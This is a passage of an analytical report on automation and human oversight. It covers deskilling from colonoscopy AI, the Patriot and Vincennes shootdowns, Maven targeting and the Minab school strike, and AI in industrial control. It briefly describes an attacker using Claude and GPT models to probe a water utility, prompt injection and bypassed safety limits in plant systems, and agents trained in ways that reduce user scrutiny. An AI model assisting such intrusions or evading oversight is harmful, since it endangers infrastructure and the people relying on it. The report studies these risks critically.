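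The best-known evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI to mark possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Because the clinics were running a randomised trial, the AI switched on automatically on some dates and off on others. The researchers could therefore compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

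The share of unaided examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

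The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have caused the fall. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that a heavier workload might explain the result. Budzyń and colleagues trace the increase to the suspension of Poland's screening programme, which freed capacity for diagnostic patients. The doctors' total workload may therefore have risen much less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies. But patients from the waiting list could also have differed from earlier ones in ways the researchers did not measure.

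The fall was also uneven. Detection rates fell most in the clinics where they started highest, which could mean that those clinics' early results were partly luck. The rate fell by only 2.9 points among the 14 male doctors, which could be chance, and by 15.1 points from a high starting level among the five women. A general loss of skill should be more widespread, although results from groups this small are unreliable.

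Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have changed their habits, for example by waiting for the AI's markings and searching less. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the screen when they used such software. If habit is the cause, the problem is closer to the loss of attention that Bainbridge described than to the loss of skill, and it might disappear quickly once the AI is gone.

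A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), is consistent with that. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then after it was removed. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

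| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. The apparent lasting gain among the less experienced doctors almost vanished once the analysis adjusted for which doctors did the examinations. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest loss.

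Both studies may be right. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The studies also used different AI products and counted different growths, so small adenomas that affected the Polish rate would not have counted in Norway. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and his Polish co-authors describe the Polish study as a source of hypotheses. The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study.

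Neither trial settles what happens to doctors who learn with AI from the beginning, the generation Bainbridge worried about. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better, but it was a retrospective study of only six people.

### Remedies for people who supervise agents

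*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. It argues that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires, because users do less of the underlying work and lose track of what the agent is doing. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Users would then scrutinise the agent even less.

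This is a plausible extension, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper's tone suggests. Much of it comes from people's own accounts of losing concentration, and from studies of people who wrote essays or answered questions with a chatbot. None of it measures how well someone supervises an agent after a year of doing so. The paper considers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. It responds that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to follow as they happen. That difference makes adaptation harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

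The paper proposes remedies such as making users record their own view before they see the agent's and barring anyone who benefits from an action from approving it. It does not report testing any of them with people supervising agents, and the evidence from elsewhere is uneven.

Planted errors are mistakes that an employer inserts into an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. A supervisor who misses them might get a break, other work or retraining. The method clearly works as a measurement, since Anthropic used a planted command to show how few testers read their prompts, but this doesn't show whether it keeps supervisors alert. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the machine.

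If a developer answers 100 prompts a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, planting one error a day would create ten fake dangers for every real one. After 24 working days, the employer would still know the developer's catch rate only to within about 20 percentage points if it was near 50%. Planted errors are therefore better suited to measuring a whole team than to deciding when one person needs a rest.

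Shifts, breaks and rotation have better support in principle, because the half-hour limit on attention comes from experiments. But in those experiments people watched displays on which little happened, while a supervisor of agents more often faces too much material than too little. A break probably helps in both situations, but the right shift length could be quite different for someone supervising agents.

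The obvious remedy for lost skill is practice without the tool, and Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. In the Polish study, doctors still did 47% of their diagnostic examinations without the AI after it was introduced, far more unaided work than most practice schemes would provide. If the fall in detection was real, that practice did not prevent it. Practice may need to include feedback on what the doctor missed, or switching back and forth may itself be the problem. A trial could compare these explanations by varying how often doctors used the AI and whether they received feedback.

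### When people can afford to lose a skill

Some skills may not be worth preserving. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people sensibly practise that part less and turn to something else. A doctor who no longer scans every frame for polyps might take more care to expose the whole surface of the bowel. They call this skill reallocation and compare it to the effect of calculators and autopilots. They consider it unsafe only when an institution fails to preserve the abilities it will need if the automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

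Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends partly on how often the tool is available. If doctors use AI in a share u of examinations, the overall detection rate is:

D = u × (rate with AI) + (1 − u) × (rate without AI)

If we take the Polish figures at face value, doctors' unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards, so AI has to add 6 percentage points to make up for the loss. How much it adds is disputed. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points, but they suspect that doctors in the comparison groups had already got worse at unaided work, which would exaggerate the benefit.

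| Assumption about the AI's benefit | Rate with AI | Share of examinations that must use AI to break even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8.1 points above the original rate | 36.5% | 43% |
| 8.1 points above the reduced rate | 30.5% | 74% |
| Rate measured in the Polish clinics | 25.3% | Never breaks even |

A clinic that runs the AI nearly all the time could therefore gain overall even if its doctors became worse at working without it, provided the AI helps as much as the trials suggest. The rate measured in Poland is less encouraging, although its difference from the original 28.4% could be due to chance.

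This calculation covers only visible failures, such as a broken processor. A clinic can respond to those by postponing examinations, much as Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for plants that can stop cheaply and safely. Designers can also remove the human backup altogether, as Waymo has done by leaving the driver's seat empty, so that no backup driver has to stay skilled. An AI that starts missing polyps without any obvious sign is harder to handle, because the clinic would carry on as usual and its doctors would be less able to notice. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular work with the AI switched off. A clinic that did both would have a chance of detecting such a fault and would also learn how well its doctors still worked without AI.

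## Doctrine, training and procurement in air defence and military targeting

Military doctrine, the official guidance on how to use equipment, sets how much a weapon crew leaves to the machine. Training affects whether the crew can tell when the machine is wrong. Procurement, the process of specifying and buying equipment, determines what the crew sees on its screens. An operator may have only a minute to decide whether to fire, and that decision depends on many choices other people made earlier, sometimes decades earlier.

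### How Patriot crews came to rely on automatic mode

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces both losses to decisions that began in the 1970s. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since before the Army fielded it, and after the shootdowns he led the laboratory's efforts to improve operators' vigilance.

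Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies objects but can't fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. If the operator is slow or confused, the system therefore doesn't fire in semi-automatic mode but does in automatic mode.

Patriot's engineers took the logic for its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no airliners or friendly fighters to hit by mistake. Patriot operates in crowded airspace at lower altitudes, where objects are much easier to misclassify. Hawley's early studies suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because the software handled ambiguous cases poorly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that crews should not use that mode.

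During the Gulf War, Army crews switched their air defence system to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through every step of an engagement. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none were shot down, and the Army became very confident in the system. It then cut crew training and staffed the crews with less experienced people.

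In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about this and argued unsuccessfully with the people who developed the system and its training. Twelve years later, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

### The shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado and killed both people on board. The software had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the rules allowed the Patriot crew to fire in self-defence. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry, quoted in *Machine Failing*, found that the crew had about a minute to decide.

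Patriot also had equipment for identifying friend or foe, which sends a signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that this equipment had performed poorly in Iraq. Training exercises had already revealed the problem, and the task force said it was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Operational tests had also shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army had neither corrected this fault nor included it in operators' training. The crew had a minute to question a classification that testers knew could be wrong, and nothing in their training gave them a reason to doubt it.

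Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the Patriot battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt.

Commanders had meanwhile looked for a way to get a second look before each launch. They kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. About a week after the F-16 incident, this arrangement failed:

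1. Interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.
4. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and destroyed it. The pilot died.

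This was mode confusion. The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The order meant "prepare" in one mode and "fire" in the other, so the commanders' added safeguard depended on someone at headquarters remembering a setting at another site.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight. He writes that in both shootdowns the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and that their commanders had encouraged them to trust the system.

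### Why so many of the targets were friendly

Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the war, two of them against friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* gives three out of 12, apparently because it includes the F-16. Even a very accurate system can produce shares this high if friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemy missiles, so neither figure shows that the software could hardly tell friend from enemy.

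Suppose that a radar tracks 1,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy missile. It recognises every missile, and it mistakes one friendly aircraft in 5,000 for a threat:

- Friendly aircraft classed as threats, per enemy missile: 1,000 × 1/5,000 = 0.2
- Share of all "threats" that are friendly: 0.2 / 1.2 ≈ 17%

These numbers are invented, but they show how a system could classify 99.98% of friendly aircraft correctly and still aim one shot in six at its own side. A crew that watches it handle hundreds of flights without a mistake has good reason to trust it in general. But the crew most needs to doubt it on the rare occasions when it reports a threat, and its record on those flights is little help in judging whether such a report is correct.

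In a heavy missile attack, real threats would be more common, and operators who insisted on checking each one could be overwhelmed. Hawley accepts that automatic mode is needed then, but he criticises the Army for making it the normal way of working without adapting it to skies full of friendly aircraft.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, overcorrected by barring them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No more Iraqi missiles came, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission first. The rule therefore prevented further accidents largely by taking Patriot out of the war.

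### What the Army changed in training

Before 2003, Patriot training concentrated on getting crews certified. The Army's own inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. A crew that has only practised fixed responses does badly when something unusual happens, as does the software.

The Defense Science Board task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control. Hawley's account suggests that this would not be enough without good training, because a badly trained crew may never use that control well. He writes that a system operated by such a crew is, in practice, fully automated.

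By 2017 the Army had added another layer of oversight to engagement decisions. It also trained crews on incidents like those of 2003 and taught them how to question the system's classifications. But courses were not much longer, operators still moved on before they became really proficient, and similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. Hawley has a stake in showing that the Army should have listened to him, and his description is now nearly ten years old, but the Defense Science Board and the Army's own board support much of his criticism of the system as it was in 2003.

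### The Vincennes and its Aegis system

The Navy's Aegis system, used on warships, can automate every step from tracking aircraft and missiles to firing at them. In its best-known accident, however, people decided to fire. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar.

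The crew reported that the plane was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly shown it climbing. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) claims that Aegis also identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected that identification. It presents the case as an example of how harmful algorithm aversion can be. The account of the investigation in *Machine Failing* supports only the claim that the altitude data were accurate.

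Even the narrower claim is uncertain, because the crew may never have knowingly overruled the computer. The display showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier versions of such systems. In the 1970s he argued fiercely for an indicator showing changes in altitude, but he lost the argument.

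There is also evidence that Aegis changed the airliner's track number to match one entered by another American ship, then gave the old number to a US Navy plane landing on an aircraft carrier. Anyone on the Vincennes who asked about the old number would have received correct data about the Navy plane, which was descending. Alternatively, someone may have misread the shrinking distance to the airliner as its altitude.

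Under either explanation, telling the crew to trust Aegis more would not have helped, because they believed they were already reporting what it showed. An alert when a tracking number changed, or the indicator Jaffe wanted, would have addressed the mistake directly.

Doctrine alone does not explain why some crews are safer than others. Patriot crews in 2003 let the machine fire by default, while the crew of the Vincennes had to choose to fire, and both killed people they should have protected. Crew experience may have mattered more. Parts of the Navy, such as its submarines and carrier decks, have excellent safety records, which researchers credit to experienced operators and a strong commitment to safety. On the Vincennes, the crew members who handled Aegis data had little experience of using the system under stress. According to a *Newsweek* investigation, one officer who directed the ship's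 weapons was uncomfortable with computers and stuck notes on his screen.

Testing had not prepared crews for a confusing situation. Congressional auditors reported in 1988 that Aegis testers had worked at a site on land, where they couldn't fire real missiles. In tests at sea, threats came from a predictable area and other aircraft left beforehand, so crews could often guess when and from where an attack would come.

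### Whether procurement or complexity is to blame

*Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, argues that such accidents begin with the way armed forces buy software. Contractors have traditionally followed a "waterfall" process, in which they fix the requirements, then design, build, test and deliver the system. Users get to try it near the end, when changing the basic design is too expensive. Jaffe recalls that RCA sent the Navy its written specification for Aegis, and that the Navy then met with RCA once, for a few hours.

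Ding describes three ways this causes accidents. Operators get confusing screens, as on the Vincennes. Developers fail to anticipate how people will use the system, as with the Patriot clock error of 1991. Users discover faults that nobody corrects, such as Patriot's trouble identifying friendly aircraft. Ding also cites a study of military aviation accidents which found that 70% to 90% of safety-related decisions came in the concept stage, before anything was built.

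The main rival explanation is Perrow's view that complex, tightly coupled systems will have accidents whatever people do. The false missile track that led to the loss of the F/A-18 fits that view fairly well, as Ding acknowledges, because it came from an unexpected interaction between radars. The identification failures do not fit it, because Patriot operators knew about them, and so did pilots, who were afraid to fly where Patriot radars might lock on to their aircraft.

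Ding's clearest case is a 2017 collision near Singapore, in which the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly into the path of an oil tanker and ten sailors died. The ship had new touch-screen controls, and the crew had become confused about which station controlled which propeller. When the Navy modernised the system, it did not consult its own experts on how people use equipment. It surveyed ships' crews only after the collision, and they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

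For contrast, Ding describes planning software that the Air Force used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Kessel Run, an Air Force unit, had developed it in short cycles with regular user feedback. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the team made several fixes within 12 hours, while staff in contact with users told the team what the users needed.

This account convincingly explains how these particular accidents happened, but it is weaker evidence for a general theory. Most American military software came from a waterfall process, including systems that never had a serious accident, so it is not surprising that the process was behind three accidents. The Kabul operation is a single success, and a failure there would probably have sent a plane to the wrong place rather than caused a missile launch. Ding also accepts that constant updates may be wrong for the most dangerous systems,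 such as those that control nuclear weapons.

The Army also had feedback about Patriot. The original guidance warned against automatic mode, exercises and tests had exposed the identification problems, and Hawley had written his paper. Better channels between users and developers help only if someone with a budget acts on the feedback.

Hawley condemns the waterfall process as strongly as Ding does, yet he also calls the shootdowns "normal accidents" in Perrow's sense. These two views are easier to reconcile than Ding suggests. Hawley says that researchers can predict what kinds of error a system will produce, but not when. Under the design, training and doctrine the Army had in 2003, a shootdown was probably bound to happen eventually, but the Army had chosen all three and could have chosen differently.

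### The West Point experiment

Training might help future officers handle an AI's advice better than other people do. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested this in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. Everyone in this comparison group was 25 or under and had some university education.

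Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing. The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough to work out the answer.

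| Result | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not change to a right answer on the AI's advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of changing when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first two percentages are shares of all rounds, including those in which the advice was right. The last row covers only rounds with wrong advice and is adjusted for differences such as age, sex and accuracy in practice. By either measure, the cadets showed less than half as much automation bias as the public.

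Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. That conclusion is doubtful. The paper says it counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the totals suggest otherwise. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, the design would produce about this many rounds with AI advice of any kind:

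236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

The paper's analysis covers 516 rounds, so it seems to include those in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. If about half of the advice was right, cadets were counted as rejecting correct advice in 229 of roughly 258 rounds, or 89%. Cadets who scored 77% in practice can't have done that badly when given correct advice. Most had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The figures for automation bias don't have this problem, because they count only cadets who switched to a wrong answer.

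The cadets' advantage may have causes other than military training. The public scored only 52% in practice, barely better than guessing, so many of them may not have understood the task or tried hard. Adjusting for practice scores can't fully remove this difference. The public also took the test before ChatGPT had made AI familiar to most people. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as well tested. That would be sensible in real life, but in this experiment the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

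Cadets are also not serving officers, and the survey put them under little of the pressure that the Patriot crews faced. It could not measure errors of omission. Above all, nobody in authority told the cadets to trust the AI. Standing procedures could make personnel rely on a system more than its accuracy warrants, whatever their individual judgement, as Kahn and colleagues point out, and something close to this happened with Patriot.

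### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The American campaign relied on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir decision-support system that combines data from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them.

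Kahn and colleagues describe how an Army corps used Maven with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that needed over 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that staff can plan a strike in minutes, rather than hours or days, by clicking and dragging in a single program.

Whether this weakens human review depends on how commanders use the time. If software finds a file in a second instead of an hour, the analyst can spend the hour studying it. If commanders use the saved hour to approve more strikes, each target gets less attention. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* puts the number of targets suggested on the first day at roughly 1,000. Twenty people working 12 hours each would have had about 14 minutes for each one:

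20 × 12 × 60 / 1,000 = 14.4 minutes

The 14-minute figure is only an illustration, because the real number of reviewers is not public and the military prepares many targets long before a war. Still, a reviewer with 14 minutes can read a target's file but probably can't establish that it is out of date.

Accounts also differ on what the language model inside Maven did. The Decoder attributes the 1,000 suggestions to Anthropic's Claude. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The distinction matters in practice only if those officers had time to examine the points before they became targets.

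There is little evidence on whether AI targeting systems spare civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, written for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Recorded harm increased after the AI was introduced, but this doesn't show that the AI was responsible, since the conduct of a war can change for many other reasons.

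### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, most of them children, but there has been no final count.

The most authoritative public findings come from a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* summarises the mission's September 2026 report. The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the nearby Revolutionary Guard compound. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching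 indiscriminate attacks. The American government rejected the report, and has not directly accepted responsibility or published the results of the Pentagon's investigation.

Information about that investigation comes from unnamed sources. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* carries a CNN report in which two people briefed on the preliminary findings said that US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated information that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied. This is compatible with the UN mission's finding, because a missile can hit exactly the building that planners chose even if they are wrong about what it is.

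The school had once been part of a naval base. The Washington Post and outside experts analysed satellite images and found that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016 (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The military therefore had about ten years to correct its records.

At least one analyst reportedly noted the changes in 2019, but in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder, which cites the Los Angeles Times. Reviewers looked at the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the images used for the strike were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019 and should already have shown the wall. The age of the images would then not fully explain the error, because someone must also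 have missed the wall or not asked what it meant. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to suspect a mistake unless they compared new images with old ones.

A more serious claim appeared in July. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes a CNN report based on three sources. The sources alleged that the Pentagon's target-development software displayed warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that senior officials bypassed the warnings for "expediency". No published inquiry has confirmed this. If the allegation is true, the software gave appropriate warnings, and officials chose not to take the time to act on them.

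Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error in the Iran school strike, and Semafor's sources also blamed people. Just Security reported that the preliminary inquiry was nevertheless examining whether an AI-assisted targeting system caused it, alone or together with human error. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer sees the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. This is an outsider's opinion, and there is no public evidence that AI selected the school.

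Even if the AI model did not cause the mistake, the system around it could still have contributed. A person could have made the same mistake with a paper file, and American forces have hit wrong targets because of bad records before. But a faster system brings an old error to a commander sooner, along with many other targets that also need checking. The Pentagon has not disclosed how long reviewers had or what their screens showed, so it is unclear whether this happened at Minab.

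Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a news report whose sourcing is unclear. An automated comparison of old and new satellite images could well have found the wall and the new entrances, and fatigue would not affect it after hundreds of targets. It would be much less useful if it relied on the same outdated database, or if hurried commanders could dismiss its warnings as they allegedly dismissed the earlier ones.

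## How failures spread through infrastructure and between linked AI systems

The outdated record behind the Minab strike reportedly passed from one agency to another before anybody acted on it. Failures can also pass between machines without human involvement. A wrong reading in a water plant can change what a pump does, and a power cut can strand a fleet of cars that have plenty of charge. How far a failure spreads depends on what the systems share, how tightly they are connected and whether anyone can disconnect them in time.

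### The layers of industrial control

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as power, water and manufacturing. Engineers often describe it with the Purdue model, which arranges equipment in levels from the machinery up to the company's offices. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses these levels to show where companies are adding AI or might add it.

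| Level | Equipment | Example of AI use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | A small model that spots anomalies or balances loads |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predicting maintenance and advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that analyse exported data or organise work |

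In a water plant, for example, a sensor measures the pressure in a pipe and a local controller adjusts a valve to keep it steady. Operators watch the process on a screen, a site-wide system stores the readings, and office staff use them to plan repairs. If a model that only reads the stored data makes a bad forecast, the valve won't move unless a person or program acts on that forecast, whereas a model in the local controller could move the valve at once.

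Industrial companies typically use predictive models near the machinery and language models in the offices. This keeps the least predictable models away from the equipment, but the separation is incomplete. Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, which can link a controller on the plant floor directly to an outside company.

### The nine-agency guide

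CISA wrote the guide with eight other security agencies from seven countries in all, and published it on 3 December 2025, five months before the six-agency guide on AI agents. Its advice is voluntary. Four of the risks it covers matter most for how failures spread:

- Drift can set in when a plant changes its production process.
- Bypassed safety processes can result when somebody manipulates a model, its data or the software around it to get past limits that protect people and equipment.
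- Alarm overload happens when false alarms distract operators or lead them to shut down equipment unnecessarily.
- New routes for attackers appear when an AI product needs remote access to the plant, or when it accepts text that could contain a prompt injection.

When real faults are rare, an alarm is less trustworthy. Patriot crews had the same problem because missiles were rare. If a model checks 10,000 readings a day, catches the two that show a real fault and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, only about one alarm in 26 will be real. The agencies therefore tell operators to compare how often a model raises false alarms with how often true alarms occur.

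They also point out that AI can couple a plant's actions more tightly, which increases the risk of a cascading failure. Perrow blamed this tight coupling for accidents. Their firmest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

The guide has four principles:

1. Understand AI. Staff should learn how it fails and keep the skills to work without it. They should also be able to check its output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of a machine.
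2. Consider whether the plant needs AI at all, since an established technology may do the job. If the company does buy it, the contract should say what the AI does, who can use the plant's data and how operators can switch the AI off.
3. Set up governance and testing. Somebody must be responsible for each part of the system, and engineers should test it on separate equipment before it goes near the live plant.
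4. Build in oversight and failsafes, so that people can notice a fault and the plant can keep running safely without the AI.

NSA (2025), a co-author, summarised the second principle as using AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. That is sound advice, but a plant has little to base the comparison on because hardly anyone has published failure data.

### Failsafes and one-way data

A failsafe puts a system into a safe condition when part of it fails. The agencies want operators to set limits on a model's performance and on the plant's behaviour, and to return to conventional automation or manual control when either crosses its limit. They also want plans for replacing or bypassing the AI in an emergency. They advise particular caution with models that control equipment directly, because a problem can grow before an operator notices it.

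Staff may not be able to keep infrastructure running by hand for long. *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) describes a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The question was about resilience in general, not AI, and the answers were respondents' own estimates. Still, the result suggests that keeping the old automatic controls working is safer than relying on staff to take over by hand, especially if the AI has already left them with less practice.

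For models that only need to read data, the agencies prefer a "push-based" design. The plant sends selected data to a separate area, ideally over a one-way link, and the AI reads it there without a standing connection into the plant. An attacker who takes over the AI can read or corrupt its analysis but can't use the one-way link to send a command to a pump.

Even with this design, a bad recommendation can reach the plant if an engineer follows it, and a model that adjusts equipment directly needs some way to send commands back. The exported data also needs protection, because a detailed record of how a plant runs would help someone plan an attack.

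### Incidents so far

The guide describes no real case of AI failing inside a plant. Its one worked example, a system that predicts generator faults 30 days ahead, is fictional. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, forecasts that misconfigured AI will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028.

There is much better evidence of ordinary attacks and of attackers using AI. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) says that a third of organisations with industrial control systems reported incidents in the 2026 SANS survey. That figure covers incidents in general, so it shows how exposed these organisations are but not how much AI contributed.

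An unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes the part of the attack aimed at a city water utility. Claude identified a system close to the utility's industrial controls as a possible critical target and looked for a way in. The attempt failed, and WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had compromised operational systems. The models made known techniques much faster to use but did not invent new ones.

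Attacks on utilities in the summer of 2026 caused limited physical disruption. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) reports that hackers changed water pressure in some towns and that officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution.

In all these cases the AI was the attacker's tool, so they do not test the guide's advice about drift, alarms or failsafes. Companies may not disclose that a model stopped a production line, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that such failures have not happened. For now, the advice is based mainly on engineering experience with older automation.

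### The San Francisco power cut

A well-documented failure in another kind of infrastructure happened on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation belonging to the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped, even though they run on batteries and their software could handle a dark signal.

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the reply. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explained that it introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. During a larger outage one Saturday, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but requests for confirmation spiked and staff fell behind.

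Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:00 pm | First dark signals; cars have no notable trouble |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation far exceed normal volume, and replies slow down |
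| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the recall |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

A backlog like this can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Waymo has not published the rates, but suppose staff could answer 40 requests a minute and 50 arrived:

- Backlog after 30 minutes: (50 − 40) × 30 = 300 requests
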